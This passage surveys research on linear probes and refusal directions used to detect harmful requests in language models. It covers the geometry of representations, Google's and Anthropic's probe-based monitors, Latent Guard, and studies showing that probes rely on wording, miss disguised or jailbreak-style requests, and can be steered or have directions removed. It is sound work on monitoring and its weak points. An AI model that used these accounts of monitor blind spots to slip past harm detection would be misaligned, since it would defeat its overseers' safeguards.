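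Concepts in a real model don't line up with the coordinate axes. Park and colleagues convert a reading direction into a steering vector by correcting for how the output vectors vary across the vocabulary. After the correction, the directions for concepts that can vary independently, such as language and gender, should be at right angles.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts in the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and found a common direction for all but one, the relation between a thing and its parts. A direction computed only from pairs of French and Spanish words distinguished French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones. Adding the male-to-female vector to the state for "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and moved "king" out of the top five.

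Their definition doesn't extend easily to harmfulness because it requires pairs of single tokens that differ only in the concept. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no such pairs, and harmfulness has none either. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park et al. extend the approach to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether an output is about an animal, and estimate vectors for more than 900 of them. But harm may depend on a whole answer, whereas a single word can be about an animal. The survey by Lee and colleagues notes that these proofs also apply only to the last layer, while many probes read earlier ones.

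### When two directions count as the same

A probe's weights and a steering vector are easy to confuse because both are lists of numbers of the same length. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a claim about linear representation is incomplete until it specifies which changes of coordinates leave the representation the same.

Whether the direction for reading harm matches the direction for steering it can depend on the coordinates used for the activations. Suppose we double the first of two activations in a model and halve the weights applied to it, which leaves the output unchanged. Because the first activation is now twice as large, a steering vector of (1, 1) must become (2, 1) to have the same effect, and a probe with weights (1, 1) must become (0.5, 1) to give the same score. The two vectors originally pointed in the same direction,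 but they are now about 37° apart.

A model's internal vectors can be rewritten without changing its output, but the possible rewrites differ between parts of the network. Attention components compare vectors called queries and keys to decide which earlier positions to draw on. Yao and colleagues show that these vectors can be rewritten in so many ways without changing the output that a fixed measure of angle has no meaning there. The same rewrites don't affect the residual stream, so they don't rule out comparing angles in it. None of this changes a probe's score for a defender with one fixed model. It matters for the broader claim that harmfulness has a single direction, because that claim should not depend on how the model is written down.

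### Features that a model stores but a linear probe misreads

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, make a different distinction. A model represents features linearly if its activations are a sum of one vector aᵢ per feature, each multiplied by the feature's strength zᵢ:

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

The features are linearly accessible if there is also a probe vector bᵢ for each one, such that bᵢ · h is close to zᵢ. The first property doesn't guarantee the second, because a probe also responds to other features:

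bᵢ · h = zᵢ(bᵢ · aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ · aⱼ) over all other features j

Suppose a harm probe adds 1 to a text's score for the harm feature and 0.05 for each of 20 harmless features. A text with all 20 harmless features and no harm then scores 1, the same as a text with only the harm feature.

A model can avoid this interference by using more dimensions. If at most k of m features are active at once, a non-linear method can recover them all from about k log(m/k) dimensions, up to a constant factor. Garg and colleagues prove that linear probes need at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions, and that about k² log m are enough. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the dimensions needed for non-linear recovery, but nearly quadruples them for linear recovery. Giving each probe a threshold doesn't reduce the number needed much.

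These results do not rule out linear probes for harm. The number of features a layer can hold still grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, even if linear probes must be able to read them all. The lower bound also assumes that a model must make every feature readable in every combination. A model could instead keep one important feature, perhaps harmfulness, free of interference and let the others overlap.

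### Why none of these claims guarantees detection

Even if harmfulness is linear in all three of Park and colleagues' senses, some harmful outputs may not activate the direction. Suppose a model's state consists of two activations, x and y, and the model produces harmful text whenever either is above 1. A researcher has collected harmless states near (0, 0) and harmful ones near (2, 0). The differences between them lie along one line, a probe on x separates them perfectly, and adding (2, 0) to a harmless state makes the output harmful. The state (0, 2) also produces harmful text, but the probe gives it a score of 0, about the same as the harmless states.

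The researcher's three findings about the x direction are correct, but they apply only to the states the researcher collected. The probe on x would support the fixed-detector claim only if no reachable state with a low reading on x led to harm.

### What identical outputs reveal about the last layer

Lee and Kondor (2026) prove in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that if two models give the same outputs, the models' final-layer states must be related by an affine map. An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector.

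Suppose the final vectors are h(x) and h′(x) for an input x, both with d numbers, and the output matrices are W and W′, arranged so that Wh(x) lists the logits. If the logits agree for every input in some set,

W h(x) = W′ h′(x)

then there is exactly one invertible matrix M such that h′(x) = M h(x) for all of those inputs. To find it, choose d tokens whose output vectors in the first model are linearly independent, and let V and V′ contain only the rows for those tokens. Then V h(x) = V′ h′(x). Both matrices are invertible, so

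M = V′⁻¹V

Softmax probabilities determine only the differences between logits, so for real language models the argument uses differences between output vectors. If the output layer adds a constant to each logit, the states may also differ by a constant shift, so the general result is an affine map.

The theorem assumes that the logits are identical, the two final vectors have the same length, the states span the whole space, and both output matrices have full rank. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) builds on a 2021 result by Roeder and colleagues to prove an earlier version that doesn't need the spanning or equal-length assumptions. Without those two assumptions, only the parts of the states that affect the probabilities have to be linearly related. If a model's output matrix ignored one number in the final vector, two models with identical outputs could have any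 values there.

The requirement of identical outputs is harder to relax. Lee and Kondor show that if two models' logits nearly agree, their states are nearly related by a linear map, with an error that depends on the output matrix. If the logit vectors differ by a root-mean-square distance of 0.1 and the smallest singular value of the second model's output matrix is 0.5, the error is at most 0.2. But similar probabilities don't guarantee similar logits. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models' probabilities can be arbitrarily close while their states are far from linearly related.

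Two models can have nearly the same output probabilities but very different internal states, because large changes in the logits of unlikely tokens barely affect the probabilities. If one model gives three tokens logits of 20, 0 and −5 and another gives them 20, −5 and 0, two of the logits differ by 5. The distance between the distributions is only about 0.00000001 nats, because both models give the first token almost all the probability. Nielsen and colleagues found a similar effect in image classifiers, some of which performed about equally well but had very different internal states.

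The theorem means that if a linear probe separates harmful from harmless inputs at the last layer of one model, an equivalent probe does so in any model with identical outputs. It doesn't show that such a probe exists. It also compares two models on the same input, whereas a defender has to deal with different inputs that lead one model to harmful text, and the activations for those inputs don't have to be similar. The proof doesn't apply to earlier layers, where Lee and Kondor expect the relation between equivalent models to be looser or more complicated.

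Lee and Kondor trained probes for five concepts on Qwen2.5-7B, then transferred them to Mistral-7B by running the same unlabelled texts through both models. They used no labelled examples from Mistral. The AUROC on Mistral ranged from 0.67 for jailbreaks to 0.97 for sentiment. The probe for harmful content did almost as well on Mistral as on Qwen, 0.773 compared with 0.791. When they transferred the probes to a model with random weights, four of the five did little better than chance. Trained models therefore seem to arrange some of this information in similar ways, even when their outputs differ, but the weaker jailbreak result shows that the similarity is only partial.

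### Polynomial probes and the sign of xy

Lee and Kondor use the affine theorem to decide which families of probes make sense. If two equivalent models can differ by an affine map, a probe family should be able to produce the same scores in either model's coordinates. They also require the family to be a finite-dimensional linear space, so its power is limited and the sum of any two of its probes is also in the family. The only families of continuous functions that satisfy both conditions, apart from the one containing only zero, are polynomials up to some fixed degree. Degree 1 gives linear probes, and degree 2 adds squares and products of activations.

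Other restrictions can depend on the coordinates. A family that allows squares but no products can express x² − y². Rotating the axes by 45°, so that u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2, turns the same function into 2uv, which the family can't express. Small neural networks fail the second condition instead, because adding two of them may require a larger network. The theorem is not evidence that small networks make bad detectors.

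Four points show what degree 2 adds. As in the earlier four-token model, let (1, 1) and (−1, −1) be harmful and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) harmless, so that the label is the sign of xy. The average of each class is (0, 0), so a probe built from the difference between the averages has no direction at all. No other line works either. A linear probe with weights w₁ and w₂ and constant b would need

w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0

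to flag both harmful points, and adding these gives b > 0. To pass both harmless points, it would need

w₁ − w₂ + b ≤ 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

which gives b ≤ 0. Every linear score on these points has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, while the product xy separates them perfectly. When Lee and Kondor embedded the same pattern in 64 dimensions, linear probes were right 50.1% of the time and quadratic ones 100%.

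A full quadratic probe on 4,096 activations has about 8.4 million coefficients, compared with 4,097 for a linear one, so it can easily overfit. Lee and Kondor mostly used a smaller version with about 12,000 coefficients, which multiplies two weighted sums and adds a third. They tested it on subject–verb agreement, which depends on whether the subject and verb are both singular or both plural. Its inputs were the scores of linear probes on the two words. In three small models, the AUROC rose from 0.73–0.76 with a linear combination of these scores to 0.90–0.96 with the product.

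They also tried a safety task, in which the probe had to flag both answers to risky requests and refusals of harmless ones. If x is 1 for risky requests and −1 for harmless ones, and y is 1 for refusals and −1 for answers, then xy is negative for both mistakes. The AUROC was 0.906 for a linear combination of the two scores and 0.976 for their product. In this idealised version, the task needs a product because it puts two different mistakes under one label. However, a defender usually wants to catch only answers to risky requests, which are at (1, −1), and the linear rule x − y > 1 separates that point from the other three.

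A model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello shows the same effect. Nanda and colleagues (2023), as described in the survey by Lee and colleagues, found that linear probes for whether a piece was black or white were only 62% to 75% accurate, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. If one direction represents whose piece it is and another represents which colour moves next, the piece's colour is the product of the two. A linear probe for harm could therefore fail because the defender's definition of harm differs from the categories the model represents, even when the model encodes all the information needed to apply that definition.

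### Features that are not single directions

Researchers have also found features that a single direction can't describe. According to the same survey, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 small and Mistral-7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. A circle lies in a plane, so this is still compatible with the idea that a concept occupies a linear subspace. If the seven days are evenly spaced, a line can separate Monday from the other six, but it can't separate Monday and Thursday from the other five, because other days lie between them on both sides.

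Labels that alternate repeatedly are harder still to separate. Lee and Kondor placed 2N points around a circle and gave them alternating labels. For each N from 2 to 8, polynomial probes of degree N − 1 did no better than chance, while those of degree N were at least 98.5% accurate. If harmful and harmless states alternate in many places, even a quadratic probe won't separate them.

Csordás and colleagues (2024) found concentric representations of a token's position in recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. Here a vector's length matters as well as its direction. Suppose harmless states lie on a circle of radius 1 and harmful states on a circle of radius 3 with the same centre. Any line that keeps all the harmless states on one side also leaves some harmful states there. A quadratic probe can separate the two groups by classifying a state as harmful when x² + y² > 4.

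Linear representation may also depend on how often something appeared in a model's training data. According to the survey, Merullo and colleagues (2025) found linear representations of relations between things that often appear together in text, such as a country and its capital, but not of relations between things that rarely do, such as a company and its chief executive. Nobody has shown that the same is true of harm. If it is, a linear probe will be least reliable on harms that rarely appear in the training data, for which a defender also has the fewest examples.

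### From one refusal direction to 55 kinds of harm

The best-known linear result about harmful requests concerns refusal. Arditi and colleagues (2024) computed a vector from the difference between average activations. They then intervened on a model's activations in two ways, by adding the vector and by removing its direction. Both interventions worked, which they took as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues object that the two interventions use the vector differently. Doubling the vector doubles the effect of adding it but doesn't change what removal takes out, because removal depends only on the vector's direction. Both experiments can therefore succeed without showing that refusal has one direction in every sense.

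Later studies, including one by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), treat refusal as having several dimensions. A model can also encode refusal and harmfulness separately, so even a single refusal direction wouldn't imply a single harm direction.

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, looked for the structure of harmfulness directly. They trained a linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons, on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then measured how many dimensions the 55 weight vectors occupied. If σ₁ to σ₅₅ are the singular values of the matrix that contains these vectors, the share of their total squared length that lies along the best single direction is

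σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ₅₅²)

This share was at least 95% in all but one layer, which suggests that the probes had learned nearly the same direction.

The harms may have less in common than this suggests. Shah and colleagues used only ten prompts for each kind of harm and compared them with ten harmless prompts from a general collection of instructions. If the probes all learned to recognise the harmless prompts, their weights would be similar even if the model encoded each harm differently. One direction can also account for a high share of the total when the probes have real differences. For example, if each weight vector is the sum of a common part of length 5 and an individual part of length 1, all at right angles to one another, one direction accounts for about 96% of the total. Every probe still has a component that no other probe shares.

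The probes' average accuracy fell from 90% on held-out examples from the collections used in training to 65% on examples from other collections. Some of the highest-scoring words, such as "say", "top" and "stopped", had little to do with harm.

Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probes were also highly accurate, and their weight vectors also pointed in similar directions to one another, though less closely than the first set. The activations therefore distinguish the harmful prompts from the harmless ones in more than one direction. This helps a defender, who can combine several probes, but it is evidence against the idea that one direction carries all the information.

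They also changed the activations while the model answered 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction most common to the probes raised the share of safe answers only from 89% to 91%, and removing all 55 directions had the same effect. Because 89% of the answers were already safe, this test could hardly have shown a large improvement. Subtracting a multiple of the common direction worked much better, cutting the success rate of one automated jailbreak from 94% to 50%. Stronger steering eliminated unsafe answers on the 100 requests but slightly reduced the model's general ability.

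### Detecting, steering and removing

An independent researcher's informal experiment, posted on a forum in April 2026, compared using a direction to detect a behaviour with using it to reduce that behaviour. It covered refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in several open models. For each behaviour, the researcher found one direction from the difference between average activations and another by logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear classifier. Nearly all the directions detected the behaviour well, with an AUROC of at least 0.91, and subtracting more of any of them steadily reduced it.

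Removing the directions gave less consistent results. In Llama-3, removing either direction reduced refusal. In Gemma-2, removing the difference between averages made refusal slightly more common, while removing the logistic-regression direction reduced it. For sycophancy in Llama-3, the results were the other way round. In Mistral-7B, neither method reliably found a direction whose removal reduced refusal. These are preliminary results from one person, and they concern refusal and sycophancy rather than harmful generation.

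The researcher's explanation is that a direction can mix the cause of a behaviour with something that merely accompanies it in the training texts, such as formality or sentence length. Suppose harmful output depends only on whether x is above 0.5, and y measures formality. If the harmless training texts are at (0, 0) and the harmful ones at (1, 3), the difference between them is (1, 3). As a probe, this direction gives the harmful texts a score of 10 and the harmless ones 0. Now take an informal harmful text at (1, 0):

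- As a probe, the direction gives it a score of 1, well below a threshold of 5 halfway between the two groups.
- Subtracting (1, 3) moves it to (0, −3), which stops the harmful output.
- Removing its component along (1, 3) moves it only to (0.9, −0.3), so the output is still harmful.

The direction passes the detection and steering tests on the training texts, but the probe misses an informal harmful output. The removal test on the informal text reveals the problem, because most of what the model relies on remains after the direction is removed.

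A failed removal test doesn't prove that the model never uses a direction, since later components may restore the information. A successful one is better evidence of a necessary trace, but it also has limits. Let v be a direction of length 1. Removing it changes a state h to

h − (v · h)v

If removing the component of h along v made the output harmless for every harmful state, then v · h would have to be nonzero in all of those states, because removing a zero component changes nothing. But, as with the pruned weights, v · h could be positive or negative, and harmless states could have the same values. Experiments also test only a sample of prompts, and they usually find that removal makes the behaviour rarer but doesn't eliminate it.

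## What current probes read when they flag harm

Features other than formality can also accompany harm and mislead a probe. Harmful requests tend to share topics and vocabulary, and a model is often about to refuse them. A probe that responded only to the wording, or only to the coming refusal, would pass many of the same tests as a probe for harm. But it would fail in the cases where a defender most needs it, when someone words a harmful request in an unfamiliar way or the model doesn't refuse.

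### Google's probes for cyberattack requests

Kramár and colleagues set out to detect cyberattack requests in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because many harmless ones look similar. For example, students ask how hackers carried out a famous breach, and programmers ask for help finding weaknesses in their own code.

The probes read one layer in the middle of the model. The simplest probe averages a linear score over all the positions in the prompt. It fails on long prompts because a short harmful request hardly affects the average. For example, if a prompt of 900,000 tokens contains a 50-token request whose tokens each score 10, and every other token scores −1, the average is still about −1.

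Taking the highest score at any position would solve that problem but create another, because every extra token adds a chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of setting off the probe, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would set it off about 59% of the time. Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise, which they trained without any long prompts. Their probe passes each activation vector through a small neural network, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and uses the highest of these averages.

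The table compares its errors with those of the simple linear probe and those of Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when instructed to classify the prompt.

| Test prompts | Error | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | False alarm | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts | False alarm | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless cybersecurity questions | False alarm | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
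| Harmless cybersecurity conversations | False alarm | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attack requests | Miss | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests in long prompts | Miss | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn into attacks | Miss | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attack requests in known jailbreaks | Miss | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attack requests that a model disguised | Miss | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

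Flash had a slightly lower weighted average of these errors than the selected probe (2.04% compared with 2.64%), but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Sending the least certain 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide.

The selected probe responds to more than the topic. It flagged 91% of the short attack requests but 7% of the harmless cybersecurity questions. Still, it flagged those questions about ten times as often as ordinary short prompts, so the topic probably raises its score. Its training examples included harmless cybersecurity questions, so it had to learn some difference between them and the attacks. That difference could be the harm or the way people phrase the two kinds of request.

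### Anthropic's probe for whole exchanges

Cunningham and colleagues' probe scores an exchange as the model answers. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to break a model's safeguards. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. It did almost as well as a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that they had fine-tuned to classify the text. Probes that read fewer layers did worse.

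The probe and the text classifier also tended to make different mistakes. Their scores on the attacks were less closely correlated than those of two text classifiers, and combining them worked much better than using either alone. The activations may contain useful information that the text classifier doesn't pick up. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which suggests that it relies partly on topic. Its training labels came from another text classifier, so it learned to predict that classifier's labels, including any mistakes.

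Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that the full system adds about 1% to computation. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on that system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions, but none that drew detailed answers to all eight.

One such failure in 198,000 attempts is a good record for the system, but it doesn't show that the probe made the system harder to break. An earlier version with two text classifiers and no probe had five such failures in 569,000 attempts. That rate would produce about 1.7 failures in 198,000 attempts, so the difference could easily be chance. The clearer benefit is that the system with the probe needed about an eighth of the computation.

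### Harmfulness and refusal at different positions

A model may recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of recognition and refusal at two token positions in three models with seven to eight billion parameters. The first is the last token of the user's request, such as the question mark in "How should I store bleach?". The second, a few tokens later, is the last of the markers that open the model's turn, just before the answer. At both positions, the model has processed the whole request.

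At each position, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. If m₁ is the harmful average and m₀ the harmless one, they scored the activations h for a new request by

s(h) = cos(h, m₁) − cos(h, m₀)

The score is positive when h is closer in direction to the harmful average. The most informative cases are harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. At the end of the request, most of these cases scored according to whether the request was harmful, but just before the answer, most scored according to whether the model refused.

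Zhao and colleagues then changed the activations to see whether the two directions had different effects. After each harmless request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to reply "Certainly" or "No". When they added the direction from the end of the request, the model began to reply "Certainly", as if it judged the request harmful. When they added the direction from just before the answer, it generally kept replying "No". So the second direction seems to make the model refuse without changing its judgment of the request.

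Latent Guard, a detector built from the first position using 200 examples, averages s over all layers at the end of the request and flags the request if the average is positive. It flagged 42% to 75% of the harmful requests that the models had answered because of persuasive wording, compared with 0% to 18% for Llama Guard 3, a separately trained safety classifier. Among plainly worded harmful requests that the models had answered, it flagged 94% in Llama-2 but only 59% in Llama-3 and 55% in Qwen2. Fine-tuning the models to accept harmful requests hardly changed its scores, which fits Llorente-Saguer's results on models that no longer refuse.

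### Separating judgment from planned refusal

If Latent Guard reads a judgment that doesn't depend on refusal, it could catch harmful requests that the model is about to answer. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested this on 15 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They treat a monitor's score for a request x as a mixture:

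s(x) = a J(x) + b P(x) + noise

J is a judgment of the request, and P reflects how likely the model is to refuse it. A monitor with a large b can appear very accurate on ordinary requests because models usually refuse the harmful ones. But any wording that makes the model less likely to refuse also lowers the monitor's score.

The scores alone don't reveal a and b, because a model's plan to refuse depends on many of the same features as a judgment of harm. Mishra and colleagues therefore compared models that behave differently. For two models, A and B, they took only the requests that one refused and the other answered. Let π_AB be the AUROC with which A's monitor predicts A's refusals on these requests, and π_BA the AUROC with which B's monitor predicts B's. The disagreement statistic is

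Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

Suppose A refuses requests 1 and 2, B refuses requests 3 and 4, and both monitors give the four requests scores of 8, 6, 7 and 3. Pairing each request A refuses with each one it answers gives four pairs. The refused request scores higher in three of them, so π_AB is 0.75. The same scores give B an AUROC of 0.25, and Π is 0. Π is 0 for any scores the two models share, because B refuses exactly the requests that A answers. If each monitor instead gave its own model's refusals the highest scores, both AUROCs and Π would be 1.

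Real values don't get that high, partly because the refusal labels contain errors. The probability that a model's first word opens a refusal should measure its plan almost purely, but its Π was 0.45 to 0.49. Latent Guard's median Π was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the answer. Another test compared harmful requests that equal shares of the other models refused. Latent Guard's score predicted which of these the model itself refused with AUROCs of 0.59 and 0.76 at the same two points.

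These results support Zhao and colleagues' main finding in many more models. They don't prove that the earlier position contains only a judgment, because a plan to refuse that all the models shared would also give a Π of 0. One of the original arguments also looks weaker. Zhao and colleagues found that Llama-3's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96% to 59% when they left out the markers before the answer, and took this as a sign that refusal forms at those markers. When Mishra and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 models, incoherent text mostly replaced the lost refusals, and the models didn't comply more often.

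### How many harmful requests the probes caught

A monitor can be independent of refusal and still detect harm poorly. All the activation monitors Mishra and colleagues tested had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on held-out requests similar to the training examples, so they built a harder test. It included 1,712 harmful requests in altered forms, such as slang, misspellings, persuasive arguments and jailbreak-style prompts. It also included 536 harmless requests, some in the same jailbreak style and others with alarming words, such as a request for a plan to "assassinate procrastination".

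The typical model refused 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. To compare monitors with these refusals, Mishra and colleagues set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless requests as the model had refused. They tested 38 activation readers, each combining a method, a training set and one of the two positions. The table shows medians over the 15 models for some of these readers and for several classifiers that used only the text.

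| Detector | What it reads | AUROC | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | – | – | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard | End of the request | 0.62 | 23% |
| Latent Guard | Just before the answer | 0.78 | 43.9% |
| Linear probe | End of the request | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Small neural-network probe | End of the request | 0.81 | 36.0% |
| Word-frequency classifier | Text | 0.75 | 23.9% |
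| Linear classifier on sentence vectors | Text | 0.79 | 32.7% |
| Small neural network on sentence vectors | Text | 0.81 | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 0.81 | 39.5% |

Latent Guard used 200 examples, as in its original design. The probes and the text classifiers, except Llama Guard 3, used the same 4,000 examples. The sentence vectors came from a separate small model that turns text into a list of numbers.

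At the end of the request, where the activations depend least on the model's plan, the probes did about as well as classifiers that used the sentence vectors, and neither did clearly better than the model's own refusals. The probes had a narrower advantage there, on harmful requests with persuasive wording. The linear probe's AUROC on these requests was 0.11 higher than the linear text classifier's, and the difference was clear in all 15 models. The activations therefore added some information, but the probe needed thousands of labelled examples to use it.

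Latent Guard caught the most when it read the position just before the answer. Although the medians are 44% and 32%, the typical improvement within a model was smaller, at 7.4 percentage points. The monitor flagged 94% of the harmful requests that the model refused and 18% of those that it appeared to answer. With a refusal rate of 32%, this gives roughly

0.32 × 0.94 + 0.68 × 0.18 ≈ 0.42

so any improvement over refusal has to come from the 18%. Many of these apparent answers may not be harmful. Mishra and colleagues identified refusals by searching for set phrases, which misses a refusal in other words. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful requests that the search had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. The audit didn't focus on the replies that Latent Guard flagged, however. When the researchers read the openings of 12 of those, three or four complied outright. The monitor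 therefore catches some real compliance, but it's unclear how much.

Results from the other readers suggest that the improvement comes from measuring the plan to refuse more finely than a yes-or-no label can. Just before the answer, monitors built to find a refusal direction did about as well as Latent Guard. Training linear probes there on more examples labelled for harm made them worse. With 200 examples, they caught 8.2 percentage points more than the model's refusals did, but with 4,000 they caught 2.5 points fewer, and their scores depended less on the plan. Of all 38 readers, those with a Π of at least 0.25 beat refusal by 4 to 10 points, while the rest, all at or below 0.18, gained at most 3 points.

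The one exception came when Mishra and colleagues set the thresholds using only the harmless requests with alarming words. Probes with little dependence on the plan then caught about 50 points more than refusal did, while the text classifier trained on the same examples gained only about 3. But the linear probe had learned to ignore alarming words and respond to jailbreak wording, so at that threshold it also flagged 59% of the harmless requests in jailbreak style, compared with 4% that the models refused.

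Mishra and colleagues' results show that a high AUROC on familiar requests is poor evidence that a probe detects harm itself. But none of this shows that the Google and Anthropic probes merely predict refusal. Those probes combine scores from many positions, whereas Mishra and colleagues tested probes on single positions, and a single-position probe could miss a judgment spread across several tokens.

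### Probes that learn the wording

Some researchers treat such high scores as evidence that a model already represents whether content is harmful. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) reports F1 scores of 99% on one dataset and 83% and 84% on two others for neural-network probes with 12.6 million parameters, trained on Llama-3.1-8B. The training and test examples for each probe came from separate parts of the same dataset, so the probe could have learned whatever distinguishes harmful examples in that dataset.

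In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on harmless instructions from one collection and harmful questions from another, using seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same sources. They report that accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on new collections. In their detailed results, it fell by 56 to 99 points on two new sets of harmful requests and by 4 to 21 points on a new set of harmless ones.

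One probe recognised none of the harmful requests in a new set. It may have learned to tell questions from instructions, because one of the harmful training sets consisted of questions and the harmless one consisted of instructions. The threshold could also explain part of the drop in accuracy. If all the scores in a new set are lower, harmful requests can fall below a fixed threshold even when they still score above the harmless ones. We can't tell from accuracy at one threshold whether this happened or the signal was lost completely.

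A second experiment gives better evidence that the probes relied on wording. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless requests without changing their meaning, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate on the original collections, and even probes on the first layer were 94% to 98% accurate.

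The training data for these probes contained no harmless requests with the same structure as harmful ones, so the probes could separate the two without learning what the requests meant. Google included harmless cybersecurity questions when training its probes, and they flagged far fewer such questions. The failure may therefore come largely from the choice of training examples.

*The Illusion of Intent* (2026) describes a similar test of probes for malicious intent in AI agents. Removing the most telling words lowered the probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. The paper concludes that such probes behave like sophisticated keyword counters.

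An AUROC below 0.10 means the probes ranked harmless prompts above malicious ones more than 90% of the time, whereas a simple loss of information would have given an AUROC of about 0.5. Reversing the scores would have given an AUROC above 0.90, so what remained after the words were removed still distinguished the two groups, although this could be a side effect of removing different words from each. The result shows that the original probes depended on those words, but it does not rule out other signs of harm in the activations. In a small pilot, training on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with the same vocabulary made the probes more reliable on such pairs.

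### Why a bad probe doesn't show a missing signal

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether requests were safe. The models classified 96.5% to 100% of the requests correctly, including those from harmful collections on which the probes had failed, so the models could identify harm that the probes missed.

This doesn't quite show that the signal was present when the probe read the activations. Asking a model whether a request is safe may itself produce the relevant activations, which might never appear when the model simply responds to the request. Zhao and colleagues' steering experiment has the same limitation, since it also ended with a question about harm. Schwarz's results on same-topic pairs are better evidence, because broader training improved the probe without any such question.

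Another way to improve a probe is to combine evidence from more of the text. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, started from the probe that Cunningham and colleagues designed. Technical terms in harmless discussions of biology could still set it off, because its training gives most weight to the highest-scoring 16-token windows and so lets a few words dominate the result. He and colleagues instead train on the average of the eight highest windows:

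z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z₈) / 8

They also penalise uneven scores in harmless exchanges, but not in harmful ones, because a harmful request and the details that follow may be far apart. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the new method caught 35.55% more harmful exchanges than strong earlier probes. An increase of that size would take a probe that catches 60% of them to about 81%. The AUROC, already 0.974, also improved.

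The method doesn't guarantee that the evidence comes from different parts of the text, because the windows can overlap. If one token scores 32 and all the others score 0, each of the 16 windows that contain that token averages 2, so the eight highest windows all reflect the same token. The method improved results on He and colleagues' tests, but that doesn't show that the probe has stopped responding to individual words.

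The new method's advantage also depended on the kind of text. The exchanges about chemical and biological weapons averaged about 3,000 tokens. On shorter exchanges of about 300 tokens, covering a broader range of high-stakes topics, the new method was only slightly better than the one it modified and sometimes worse than other probes. A long exchange contains more evidence to combine, but a probe that reads a single token of the prompt can't use it directly.

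### Prompts and generated text

Most of the negative evidence comes from probes on prompts, as in the studies by Mishra and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, and in Schwarz's same-topic pairs. These results are less direct evidence about harmful outputs because the model hasn't produced any yet.

A probe's tendency to detect planned refusal is also mainly a problem before the answer begins. A model that has already written several sentences of harmful instructions probably isn't about to refuse, so a probe that measured only refusal should give those sentences a low score. Yet Cunningham and colleagues' probe caught nearly all the attacks in their test. It could have caught most of them from the prompt alone, because they counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point. Otherwise, something besides planned refusal must explain at least part of the probe's success.

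Their test also used recorded exchanges. The red-teaming they describe for their earlier systems targeted Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, but the probe in this test read activations from Claude Sonnet 4. If the recordings came from that work, Sonnet 4 was processing another model's answers, which it might have refused to write itself. Its activations could then reflect a disapproval of the text that might be weaker or absent when a model writes the harmful answer itself.

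Probes applied to a model's answer may still depend on wording, since a detailed harmful answer may contain more telltale terms than the request. He and colleagues tested whether probes depend on the visible words by fine-tuning models to use ciphers that replace individual characters. Probes trained on the original models still detected harmful exchanges in cipher with an AUROC of about 0.99. The familiar words no longer appeared in the text, so the probes must have been using information the model had recovered from it.

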